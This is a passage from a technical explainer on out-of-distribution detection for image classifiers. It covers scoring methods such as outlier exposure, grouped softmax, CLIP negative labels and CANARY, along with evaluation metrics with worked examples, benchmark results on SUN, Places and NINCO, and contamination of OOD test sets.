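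Hybrid scores, which combine logits and features, help most when the two fail on different images. To test this, Li and colleagues put confidence and Mahalanobis distance on a common scale and added them. For some ImageNet networks, the sum detected close-up photographs of textures better than either score alone. It had no clear advantage on plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection or on ImageNet-OOD, a set of objects outside the 1,000 classes. ViM, another hybrid, did not consistently outperform the simpler scores. If an unfamiliar image has the same features as a familiar one, its logits are also the same, so combining the scores cannot separate the two images.

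### Training with unfamiliar images

Developers can also train a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar images. In outlier exposure, they add a collection of such images to the training data and minimise

L = average CE(p(x), y) + α × average CE(p(x′), u)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, x is a familiar image with label y, x′ is an outlier image, and u gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The weight α sets how much the outliers count. For the cloud's probabilities of 0.926, 0.046 and 0.028, the outlier loss is 2.24. It reaches its minimum of 1.10 when all three probabilities are one third, so training now penalises confidence about the cloud.

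Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outliers from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small object photographs. The second network was better at detecting most of the unfamiliar classes, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. Landscape photographs would probably be better outliers for a street model that has to reject dunes and clouds.

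However, the outliers also reduced the network's accuracy on familiar images, by more than 10% when those images looked different from the training data. A street model trained to give low-confidence predictions for forests might therefore become worse at recognizing a car on a forest track. Developers would need to test both kinds of image.

Developers can also add an extra class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the known classes. This supports Bendale and Boult's warning that an "other" class works only for images developers can foresee.

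### The "others" class in grouped softmax

Huang and Li avoid collecting outliers by using the known classes as outliers for one another. They divide ImageNet's 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artefacts, and add an "others" class to each. The network applies softmax separately within each group. During training, a photograph of a dog has the label "dog" in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven, and the loss is the sum of the groups' cross-entropy losses.

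The score, called the minimum others score (MOS), is

S(x) = −min_g p_g("others")

where p_g("others") is the probability of "others" in group g. A familiar image should have a low value in its own group, while an unfamiliar image should have high values everywhere. Suppose the street classifier has one group for vehicles and another for signs. A car might get 0.05 for "others" among vehicles and 0.98 among signs, which gives a score of −0.05. A cloud with 0.70 and 0.90 would score −0.70, and a threshold of −0.3 would reject it.

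Huang and Li introduced the groups because detection became harder as the number of classes grew. When they increased the number of ImageNet classes from 50 to 1,000, the share of OOD images that passed the confidence threshold rose from 17.34% to 76.94%. Dietterich and Guyer found that extra training classes improved detection, but their score used only the logits of the original ten classes. Extra classes may give a network more useful features while also giving a score over all the logits more chances of an accidental match, which would explain both results.

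MOS therefore addresses a problem that a three-class street model hardly has. In the vehicle group, "others" would be trained only on road signs, so the network could learn to detect flat printed surfaces rather than everything that isn't a vehicle. It might then fail to assign a cloud to "others", since a cloud has neither wheels nor a printed surface. On nature scenes such as forests and icebergs, MOS accepted about half as many images as the confidence score did, but its network had learned "others" from ImageNet's far more varied classes.

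### Detectors that compare images with words

Image-text models such as CLIP learn from pictures and their captions. One part of the model turns images into vectors and another does the same for text, so that matching images and texts have similar vectors. As *NegRefine* (2025) explains, a user can turn CLIP into a classifier without further training by writing a prompt such as "This is a dog" for each class and comparing the image with every prompt.

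The simplest OOD score for this arrangement is maximum concept matching:

S(x) = max_k exp(s_k/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)]

where s_k is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class k, and τ is a temperature. *ClusterMine* (2025) describes this as softmax confidence applied to image-text similarities. It therefore has the same weakness with a photograph of a cloud if the only prompts are for a car, a truck and a road sign.

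Unlike a street classifier, however, CLIP can compare the photograph with the word "cloud". The NegLabel method makes use of this by adding negative labels, which are words with meanings far from those of the known classes. It chooses them automatically from a large dictionary such as WordNet and computes

S(x) = A / (A + B)

where A is the sum of exp(s/τ) over the known labels and B is the same sum over the negative labels. In practice, NegLabel splits the negative labels into random groups and averages the score over them.

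Suppose the values of s/τ for a photograph of a cloud are 2, 1 and 0.5 for the known labels, and 5 and 3 for the negative labels "cloud" and "sand". Then A is 11.76 and B is 168.50. Maximum concept matching gives a score of 0.63, while the score with negative labels is 0.07.

The dictionary may also contain words that describe known classes. If "taxi" is among the negative labels, a photograph of a taxi will get too low a score, even though it shows a car. NegLabel tries to exclude such words by measuring how similar they are to the known labels. But distances between text vectors are not guaranteed to reflect differences in meaning, as Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*.

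They correct for the unwanted words statistically. Suppose a fraction q of the dictionary describes known classes and the rest does not. The average of exp(s/τ) over true negative labels is then

N = (D − qP) / (1 − q)

where D is the average over the dictionary and P the average over words for known classes. If D is 3 and P is 20 for the taxi, with q = 0.1, then N is 1.11. Subtracting the contribution of words such as "taxi" reduces the evidence against the image from 3 to 1.11. To estimate P, Peng and colleagues generate variations of the known labels' vectors. They have no labelled data from which to estimate q, so they treat it as a setting to choose.

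Other recent work also focuses on the choice of words. *NegRefine* refines the negative labels, while *ClusterMine* extracts concepts from text collections so that detection does not depend on a given list of class names. Liang and colleagues instead keep the class names and apply their logit-gap score to CLIP's similarities.

These detectors can run alongside a street classifier and screen the images it receives. They could have trouble with ordinary street scenes, because a photograph of a car under a wide sky also matches the word "sky". Factory inspection may be harder still, since the difference between an intact bottle and a slightly scratched one is difficult to express in a prompt. Liang and colleagues note that detectors with outside vocabularies generally detect only semantic shift.

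### The objection to detectors trained only on familiar classes

Li and colleagues argue that detectors relying on a classifier trained only on known classes have a basic problem that better scoring formulas cannot solve. Logit-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign, while feature-based scores measure how unusual the image's features are for a network trained to separate those labels. Both scores can therefore miss the same OOD image or flag the same familiar one.

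Li and colleagues' main example is a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, which classified 95% of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, because the network had not needed features that separate cats from dogs to tell cats from airplanes and trucks. Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537 on the dogs, barely better than guessing.

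A model's confidence can fail to flag unfamiliar images even when the known and unknown classes have little in common. Li and colleagues trained a small network only on cars and trucks, and it labelled many dogs "truck" with high confidence. Its confidence values for dogs and real trucks were nearly the same, so no threshold could have separated the two. An ImageNet network also classified many photographs of striped textures with high confidence. Wind can form similar patterns on sand, though the experiment did not include dunes.

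Familiar images can cause the opposite error. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects that each have a valid label, which justifies uncertainty in a classifier's output. Uncertainty was much higher for these images than for the average familiar image, and scores based on logits separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A street photograph with a car next to a truck could cause the same difficulty.

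To find out how much of the failure comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. Its training data includes labels for which images are which, information an ordinary detector never has. They treat the difference between the oracle's AUROC and 1 as irreducible error caused by features that do not distinguish the two groups. This error was more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, even for a very large DINOv2 network pretrained on internet images.

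In a second test, Li and colleagues kept only the most useful combinations of features. They chose how many to keep by checking which number gave the best detection on the OOD images themselves, and Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The useful information was often present, but other features obscured it. The best selection for one set of OOD images made detection worse on others, so developers cannot choose it in advance without knowing what kind of images the camera will capture.

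The same objection applies to methods that measure uncertainty about the network's weights, such as checking whether several networks disagree. Training the networks on more street photographs should bring their predictions closer together, but a cloud would be just as OOD. In Li and colleagues' experiment with a simple Bayesian classifier, detection got worse as they added familiar training data.

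Modelling the distribution of familiar images directly has the same problem. Suppose one measurement follows a bell curve centred on 0 for familiar images and on 2 for unfamiliar ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar images gives the highest scores to values near 0 and has an AUROC of about 0.86. A very wrong model centred far below 0 gives higher scores to lower values and has an AUROC of about 0.92. The wrong model does better because the unfamiliar images lie to one side of the familiar ones, but nobody could know this from the familiar images alone.

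### Replies to the objection

A defender could point out that the dog example is unusually difficult, because dogs look like cats and the network learned its features from only three classes. The oracle is also a limited standard because it is linear. A more flexible classifier might find differences in the same features that the oracle missed, so the oracle's error may not be strictly irreducible. A detector can also be useful without matching a classifier trained on the unfamiliar images.

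Li and colleagues report that pretraining on many kinds of image generally helps, that outlier exposure helps with most new classes, and that hybrids often help with textures. They maintain that none of these removes the underlying mismatch. But pretraining weakens one premise of the objection, because a network that has learned from clouds as well as cars may have features that distinguish them. Image-text models with negative labels test whether "cloud" fits the image better than "car", which is much closer to what Li and colleagues want detectors to do.

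Some failures may also come from mistakes in the test. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) examined a detector for scanned documents that had an AUROC of only 0.326. The test used memos as the unfamiliar class, but the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference set included them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and the reference set and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

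The corrected tests still largely support Li and colleagues. Balachandran recorded how networks responded when parts of them were switched off, in 19 settings with images of documents, text and other data. A linear classifier given labels for which examples were out-of-distribution (OOD) could separate them from the rest with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, but no detector without those labels performed as well.

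Many users need to know whether the classifier's answer is likely to be wrong, rather than whether the image is OOD. For them, it can be reasonable to reject a familiar street photograph if the classifier gives "car" and "truck" similar probabilities. Confidence suits this task better than it suits OOD detection, although it also misses some errors.

### What confidence misses in the features

Shin and Kim developed CANARY to find a classifier's confident mistakes. It ranks the classifier's predictions by how likely they are to be correct, but does not detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Their tests used distorted, stylised and naturally difficult photographs, each belonging to a known class.

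For any one image, confidence rises fastest when the features change in one direction, and small changes at right angles to that direction barely affect confidence. In a vision transformer with 768 features, confidence is therefore insensitive to small changes in 767 independent directions. This holds even for an ImageNet network whose 1,000 logits preserve all the information in the features, because confidence reduces those logits to a single number.

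CANARY uses the residual, which it calculates with the formula given earlier. For the vision transformer, it removes the 512 main directions of variation and keeps the other 256. It then measures the distance from the image's residual to the 100th-closest residual among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. If the network predicts "truck", for example, CANARY compares the image only with training images of trucks that the network classified correctly.

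The distance and the confidence have different scales, so CANARY converts both into percentiles among correctly classified validation images. It combines them as

S(x) = w ln(m) + (1 − w) ln(r)

where m is the percentile for confidence, r is the percentile for how typical the residual is, and w is a weight chosen on familiar images. Suppose two predictions both have m = 0.60, with w = 0.9. If one has a typical residual with r = 0.60, its score is −0.51. If the other has r = 0.02, its score is −0.85, and the system would reject it first.

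Shin and Kim chose the residual because ordinary feature distances added little to confidence. When they used distance alone, comparing an image only with training images from its predicted class, rather than with all training images, improved the ranking by 5.6 percentage points. That gain fell to about 0.2 points when they combined the distance with confidence, because confidence already contained most of the information about how well the classes were separated. Comparing within the class still helped on naturally difficult photographs.

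Across five networks and 77 kinds of shift, CANARY did at least as well as the network's own confidence in 382 of 385 cases on the main measure, but the gains were small. The chance of ranking a correct prediction above a wrong one rose from 85.37% to 85.45% for the vision transformer and from 83.18% to 84.06% for EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence was less reliable.

CANARY cannot detect an error if an image's features look entirely typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim acknowledge this limit, which resembles the failure in the experiment with cats and dogs. If a network's features for a dog match those for a cat, the dog's residual will look like a cat's.

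## How is out-of-distribution detection measured?

To measure how often a detector fails, researchers run it on two collections of photographs. One contains in-distribution (ID) images that the classifier did not see in training, such as new street photographs. The other contains out-of-distribution (OOD) images, such as dunes. The detector scores every image, and researchers check how well the scores separate the two collections. The result depends on the classifier and both collections as well as the scoring formula.

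### Counting pairs

Suppose four street photographs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and three landscapes score 0.85, 0.6 and 0.3. The table shows the effect of lowering the threshold.

| Threshold | Street photographs accepted | Landscapes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.7 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

Plotting the share of street photographs accepted against the share of landscapes accepted gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the AUROC, which also has a simpler meaning. If s₁ to s_m are the ID scores and t₁ to t_n the OOD scores, then

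AUROC = (number of pairs with s_i > t_j + half the number of ties) / (m × n)

The example's four street photographs and three landscapes form 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The street photograph with a score of 0.9 outscores all three landscapes, those with 0.8 and 0.7 outscore two each, and the one with 0.4 outscores one. The street photograph therefore has the higher score in 8 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

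AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare detectors whose scores have different scales, without choosing a threshold. But a working system needs a threshold, and AUROC gives equal weight to parts of the curve where no developer would operate the system, such as those where it rejects half of all street photographs.

### FPR95 in daily use

FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", is the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID images pass. "Positive" here means "familiar", so a false positive is a landscape that the system accepts. With only four street photographs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all four. The threshold is then 0.4, two of the three landscapes pass, and the FPR95 is 67%.

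FPR95 depends mostly on the lowest-scoring familiar images. If the lowest-scoring street photograph had scored 0.65 instead of 0.4, only one landscape would be mistaken for a familiar image and FPR95 would halve to 33%, while AUROC would rise only from 0.67 to 0.75.

Neither measure accounts for how common OOD images are. Suppose a street camera takes 10,000 images a day, of which 100 are OOD, and the detector has an FPR95 of 80%. It catches 20 of the OOD images and misses 80. It also wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,900 familiar images, or 495. Only 20 of the day's 515 alarms, about 4%, are correct.

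If q is the share of images that are OOD and F is the FPR95, the share of alarms that are right is

q(1 − F) / [q(1 − F) + 0.05(1 − q)]

Cutting the FPR95 to 40% would triple the number of OOD images caught, but only 11% of alarms would be correct. Even if the detector caught every OOD image, only 17% of its alarms would be correct, because it would still reject 495 familiar images. To reduce false alarms, the developers would have to accept more than 95% of familiar images, which would also let more OOD images through. If the camera were on a robot that spent half its time off the road (q = 0.5), 80% of alarms would be correct even with an FPR95 of 80%.

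The number of test images limits how precisely researchers can know an FPR95. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, give the standard error for n OOD images as

√[F(1 − F) / n]

which is at most 1/(2√n). With 10,000 images this is half a percentage point at most, so the 95% margin is about one point either way. With 100 photographs of dunes, the margin could be ten points. The formula assumes that the images are independent, which consecutive frames from one drive are not.

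### Precision and recall

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on the mix of images. If OOD images are the positives, precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that are flagged. A common way to estimate the area is to go through the images in order of increasing score, note the precision each time an OOD image appears, and average these values.

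The photographs in the example, from lowest score to highest, are landscape (0.3), street (0.4), landscape (0.6), street (0.7), street (0.8), landscape (0.85) and street (0.9). The precision at the three landscapes is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so the AUPR is 0.72. With ten street photographs at each of the four street scores, the AUROC would still be 0.67, but the three precisions would become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/33, and the AUPR would fall to 0.42.

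Researchers can also treat the familiar images as positives, and this choice strongly affects the AUPR. Huang and Li report an AUPR of 94.45% for softmax confidence on a set of landscapes, although almost 80% of those landscapes passed as familiar at the usual threshold. Their values appear to use familiar images as the positives. With their 50,000 familiar images and 10,000 landscapes, random scores would then give an AUPR of about 83%. To interpret an AUPR, readers need to know which images are the positives and how many of each kind the test contains.

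### Systems that may abstain

For users who mainly want to avoid wrong labels, researchers can draw a risk-coverage curve. It describes a system that labels an image when its confidence score is high and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of images the system labels, and risk is the share of those labels that are wrong. Any label for an OOD image counts as wrong.

Suppose the classifier mislabels the street photograph that scored 0.4 and labels the other three correctly. The table below shows how the risk changes as the system lowers its threshold to answer one more image at a time. The last column divides the number of mistakes by all seven images, not just those answered.

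| Images answered | Image added | Mistakes so far | Risk | Mistakes / all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | street, 0.9 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | landscape, 0.85 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 3 | street, 0.8 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 4 | street, 0.7 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 5 | landscape, 0.6 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 6 | street, 0.4 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 7 | landscape, 0.3 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The average of the risk column approximates the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. Here it is 0.36. If the score ranked the three correct answers first, it would be 0.25, the lowest value possible given the classifier's four mistakes. AURC therefore depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score ranks its answers.

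One mistake at a confidence of 0.85 raises the risk to 0.50 because the system has answered only two images by that point. The values in the last column change less sharply. Their average, 0.24, corresponds to a newer measure called AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) ranked detectors by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) and its generalized version (AUGRC). Simple scores based on class probabilities were best at finding ordinary misclassifications, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For out-of-distribution images, which scores worked best depended on the type of network and how far the images were from the training data.

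### Landscapes as a test for ImageNet models

The most useful standard test for natural scenes comes from Huang and Li. Its familiar images come from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, not from streets or factories. The OOD images come from four sources:

- iNaturalist, with 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species
- SUN, with 10,000 photographs from 50 scene categories
- Places, with 10,000 photographs from 50 scene categories
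- Textures, with 5,640 close-up patterns

The SUN and Places lists both include sky, ocean, badlands, sand desert, snowfield and marsh. They also include scenes that people have shaped, such as urban canals, ski slopes and vegetable gardens, and the SUN list includes catacombs. At least 38 of the 50 category names appear in both lists, so good results on SUN and Places are hardly independent.

The table shows some of the 2021 results for a 101-layer ResNet trained only on ImageNet-1k. KL matching compares an image's class probabilities with typical probabilities for each class. MOS is Huang and Li's own grouped-softmax score.

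| Detector | SUN, AUROC | SUN, FPR95 | Places, AUROC | Places, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | 0.783 | 79.98% | 0.768 | 81.44% |
| Energy score | 0.853 | 65.33% | 0.814 | 73.02% |
| KL matching | 0.787 | 67.52% | 0.765 | 72.61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.652 | 88.43% | 0.645 | 89.75% |
| MOS | 0.920 | 40.63% | 0.891 | 49.54% |

With confidence as the score, the detector accepted about four in five landscapes as familiar. Even MOS accepted two in five images from SUN. On Places, KL matching had a slightly lower AUROC than confidence but an FPR95 almost nine points better, so the choice of measure can change which method ranks higher.

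Averages over the four sources can also be misleading. KL matching had a much lower average FPR95 (54.30%) than the energy score (71.03%), largely because it did so well on plants and textures, but the energy score was slightly better on SUN. The SUN and Places columns are more useful than the average for anyone who needs to reject landscapes.

MOS's success depended on using ImageNet's own categories as the groups. Grouping the classes by similar features instead raised its FPR95 on SUN to 63.15%, and assigning them to eight random groups raised it to 81.89%, slightly worse than using the model's confidence alone.

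Huang and Li's finding that more classes make detection harder came from networks trained on 700 photographs per class. In another test, they fixed the total at 35,000 training photographs, so each class had fewer examples as the number of classes grew. When confidence was used to detect Places images, the FPR95 rose from 14.45% with 50 classes to 88.02% with 1,000.

A dune could be easier to reject for a street classifier than for an ImageNet model, because the street classifier has far fewer than 1,000 classes and its training images look less like landscapes. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that many SUN and Places photographs have backgrounds similar to those in a 100-class subset of ImageNet. But the street model's narrower features may miss what is different about a dune, and ImageNet results cannot show which effect is stronger.

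### Results from 2025 and 2026

Detection of these landscapes has improved greatly since 2021, mostly in networks pretrained on much larger datasets. The table shows FPR95 on SUN and Places, with ImageNet-1k as the familiar set throughout.

| Network and pretraining | Detector | SUN | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, images without labels | Confidence | 53.65% | 57.09% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, images without labels | MOS | 34.32% | 40.15% |
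| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, images without labels | MoFE | 17.38% | 24.32% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, images with captions | NegLabel | 21.84% | 31.79% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k only | Best of 21 | not reported | 64.9% |
| EVA02-L, images without labels, then ImageNet-21k | Best of 21 | not reported | 25.3% |
| DINOv3-7B, images without labels | Best of 21 | not reported | 17.8% |

The DINOv2 results come from *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Their method, MoFE, replaces the network's last block with several copies and trains each copy on one group of related classes. A small router sends each image to one of the copies. The results call for some caution because the reported average FPR95 across the four test sources is 17.01%, but the four individual figures average 15.76%.

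Replacing the 2021 ResNet with DINOv2 lowered the FPR95 on SUN by about 26 points for confidence but only about six for MOS. The detector still mattered, since MoFE let through less than a third as many SUN landscapes as confidence did on the same kind of pretrained network. Further training can undo some of the benefit of pretraining. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet in the ordinary way, detection got worse on three of the four sources.

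Peng and colleagues reported the CLIP result, which uses NegLabel's comparison of images with words outside the class list. The other three rows come from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who tried 21 detectors on each network and reported the lowest FPR95 for each set of OOD images. Developers cannot choose a detector that way before they know what the camera will capture, so 17.8% is optimistic. For DINOv3, Rozumnyi and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of the pretrained network.

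DINOv3 was trained on about 1.7 billion images, which very probably included many deserts, forests and skies. Landscapes count as OOD in this test because they have no ImageNet label, although the network may represent them well. The gap between 64.9% and 17.8% therefore suggests how much a street model could gain from broad pretraining, but not what it could achieve with street images alone. Some of the landscapes still accepted as in-distribution may also contain an object from ImageNet's list, in which case accepting them is correct.

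A detector that learns from the test images can achieve much lower figures. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) added 15 kinds of strong artificial corruption, such as noise and blur, to both the ImageNet photographs and the OOD images. On RegNetY-16GF, a large convolutional network, their detector, DART, had an FPR95 of 8.08% on SUN and 8.70% on Places, compared with 73.64% and 74.41% for confidence.

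DART keeps two average feature vectors, one for images it classifies as familiar and one for the rest, and updates both as new batches arrive. In the main tests, half of every batch was OOD, and all the OOD images in a stream came from one source. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five of their OOD sources, AUROC fell to 0.681. They report that DART can work on streams in which only 1% of images are OOD, if the two averages are stable early on. A detector that has to judge each photograph on its own can't use information from the rest of the stream, so its results are not comparable with DART's.

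In the same experiment, some detectors that rely on statistics from the training images performed very badly. On corrupted SUN photographs, the hybrid score ViM had an FPR95 of 99.14% and an AUROC of 0.235. An AUROC below 0.5 means the order is mostly reversed, so corrupted landscapes usually scored as more familiar than corrupted ImageNet objects. Results in real use could be even worse, because FPR95 assumes a threshold that accepts 95% of the corrupted familiar images. If a developer set the threshold in clear conditions, bad weather might push many familiar images below it.

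### Near and far tests in OpenOOD

OpenOOD is a benchmark that tests many detectors on the same data and reports results for near-OOD and far-OOD images separately. For ImageNet, version 1.5 has two near sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, which contain objects and living things outside the 1,000 classes. The far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, which is a varied collection of photographs. The scene datasets SUN and Places are not included, although the far sets for the small CIFAR images do include scene photographs.

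The same detector can score very differently on the two groups. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a method that compares images with words. With ImageNet as the familiar set, its FPR95 was 60.90% on NINCO, 32.30% on OpenImage-O and 18.17% on Textures. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, its FPR95 was 60.10% on the similar photographs of CIFAR-10 and 0.01% on handwritten digits. Far-OOD averages that combine such easy digits with scene photographs overstate how well detection works on landscapes.

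"Near" OOD sets are not always harder than "far" ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that EVA02-L's best FPR95 was 16.9% on NINCO, a near set, and a worse 21.2% on Textures, a far set. A network's FPR95 is only meaningful with the name of the OOD set, because the same network's best result across all their tests ranged from 1.2% on iNaturalist plants to 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, their own set of 655 images from classes that closely resemble ImageNet's.

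A change that improves detection of images that resemble the known classes can worsen detection of landscapes. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested NegLabel with two sets of negative words and averaged the results over eight image-text models. With dictionary words chosen to be far from the ImageNet classes, FPR95 was 74.6% on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 47.7% on Places. With words that a language model generated as close relatives of each class, it was 58.6% and 73.4%. The close relatives of a dog breed, for example, are other breeds, which are little help in recognising a desert.

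Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier group OOD sets by measured distance instead of using fixed groups. They compute CLIP features for the familiar images and each candidate OOD set, calculate several distances between them, and use a clustering algorithm to sort the sets into near, mid and far. The algorithm placed images of house numbers in the mid group for the CIFAR datasets but in the far group for TinyImageNet. Developers could use the same procedure to measure how far a collection of dune or forest images is from their own street photographs, although the distances would be based on CLIP's features, not the street model's.

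### Finding unknown objects pixel by pixel

Detectors for street segmentation models must score every pixel. Two benchmarks test such detectors with models that use the Cityscapes classes. Fishyscapes includes street images with foreign objects pasted in and real photographs of small obstacles on the road. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one part with unusual objects, such as animals, anywhere in the image, and another that tests only for obstacles on the road surface.

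These benchmarks treat the unknown object as the positive class, which reverses the meaning of FPR95 to the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. If an obstacle covers 10,000 pixels of a 2,000,000-pixel image, a detector with an FPR95 of 5% finds 9,500 obstacle pixels but also flags 99,500 ordinary ones, so fewer than 9% of the flagged pixels belong to the obstacle. Both benchmarks therefore also report average precision, an estimate of AUPR.

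Scoring by pixels gives large objects more weight. If a picture contains a boulder of 20,000 pixels and a box of 500, a detector that finds only the boulder catches 97.6% of the unknown pixels but only half of the objects. SegmentMeIfYouCan also scores whole objects by how well the flagged regions overlap with them, so missing the box lowers that score as much as missing the boulder.

Both benchmarks are more relevant to street models than any ImageNet test, but almost all of what they show is streets and their surroundings. In open country, a detector should flag a pond or a boulder but not sky, vegetation or terrain, because Cityscapes has labels for those. Neither benchmark measures how many false alarms a detector raises when sand, rock or forest fills the whole frame.

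## How far can the benchmark results be trusted?

A detector is right to accept a photograph of a hayfield if "hay" is one of its classifier's classes. "Hay" is an ImageNet class, but Places, a standard out-of-distribution (OOD) test set for ImageNet models, includes hayfields among its 50 scene categories, so the benchmark counts accepting them as an error. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random images from each of the usual test sets to see how common this problem is. Excluding a few unclear cases, they found an object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 59.5% of the Places images.

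They call the hayfields a categorical contamination, because the whole category overlaps with an ImageNet class. Other examples are cornfields, which overlap with the corn class, and lagoons, which overlap with seashore and lakeshore. In an incidental contamination, the category doesn't overlap with an ImageNet class, but a particular photograph shows something that belongs to one, such as a plane in a picture labelled "sky". Removing overlapping categories eliminates only categorical contamination, so someone has to look at every picture to find the incidental kind.

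Contamination can penalise the better of two networks. One Places photograph shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and ImageNet has a class for poles. A vision transformer recognised the pole with high confidence, so its detector accepted the image and the test counted a false positive. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing with much confidence, so its detector rejected the image, which the test counted as correct. The test also penalised only the transformer on another picture, in which it correctly identified oranges in the background while the ResNet-50 mistook a flying fox for a squirrel monkey.

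### The score of a perfect detector

The effect on FPR95 follows from a weighted average:

reported FPR95 = c × a + (1 − c) × F

Here c is the share of test images that contain a listed object, a is the share of those images the detector accepts, and F is the share of truly OOD images it accepts. A perfect detector has F = 0. On Places, where c = 0.595, such a detector with the usual acceptance rate of a = 0.95 has a reported FPR95 of 0.595 × 0.95, or about 57%, even though it has accepted no images wrongly. The table gives the same calculation for other test sets.

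| Test set | Images with an ImageNet object | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% | 54.2% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% |

Bitterwolf and colleagues give no figure for SUN, but it shares most of its category names with Places and probably has a similar problem.

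They then compared detectors on the Places sample before and after removing the contaminated images, using a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. The FPR95 fell from 59.5% to 39.9% for softmax confidence and from 58.3% to 32.0% for Mahalanobis distance, so the gap between the two detectors grew from 1.2 to 7.9 points. Smaller differences mean little because only about 150 images remained. The best detector changed from ViM to the energy score, but the energy score's lead of 0.7 points amounts to a single image.

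On the uncleaned sample, ViM had an FPR95 of 48.4%, lower than the perfect detector's 57%, because it rejected photographs that do contain a listed object. The formula gives a = 0.76 for the Mahalanobis results, so that detector accepted only about three quarters of the contaminated images. The listed objects in these images are often small or in the background, unlike those in a typical ImageNet photograph.

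MoFE has one of the best recent scores on Places, an FPR95 of 24.32%. If 59.5% of the full set is contaminated, MoFE must have rejected at least 59% of the images that contain an ImageNet object. By the strict definition, those rejections are errors. But for someone who wants to keep landscapes away from a classifier, rejecting a desert image that contains one small pole would be no loss, and the low score is good news. Which reading is right depends on whether the user wants the classifier to find the pole, so the test cannot settle it.

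### NINCO and its natural scenes

To avoid contamination altogether, Bitterwolf and colleagues built a new test set called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, most of them animals, plants, food and household objects. They checked every image themselves, with a network's five most likely ImageNet labels displayed as a reminder, and left out doubtful cases. They also interpreted ImageNet's class names broadly. For example, they didn't count Sumatran orangutans as OOD, even though the scientific name attached to ImageNet's "orangutan" class covers only the Bornean species.

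Only three of the 64 classes are outdoor scenes: sky, field road and forest path. They contain 264 images, or 4.5% of the set. The table shows the FPR95 for these classes with two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the vision transformer ViT-B and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B. The cosine score measures how closely the direction of an image's feature vector matches that of the nearest class average.

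| Network | Detector | Sky | Field road | Forest path | Mean of 64 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Confidence | 22.1% | 26.0% | 24.0% | 51.9% |
| ViT-B | Energy score | 25.0% | 15.6% | 3.0% | 36.9% |
| ViT-B | Mahalanobis | 27.9% | 24.0% | 3.0% | 27.5% |
| ViT-B | Cosine | 14.7% | 22.9% | 19.0% | 46.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Confidence | 20.6% | 29.2% | 13.0% | 47.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Energy score | 64.7% | 41.7% | 18.0% | 43.3% |
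| ConvNeXt-B | Mahalanobis | 17.6% | 24.0% | 9.0% | 49.6% |
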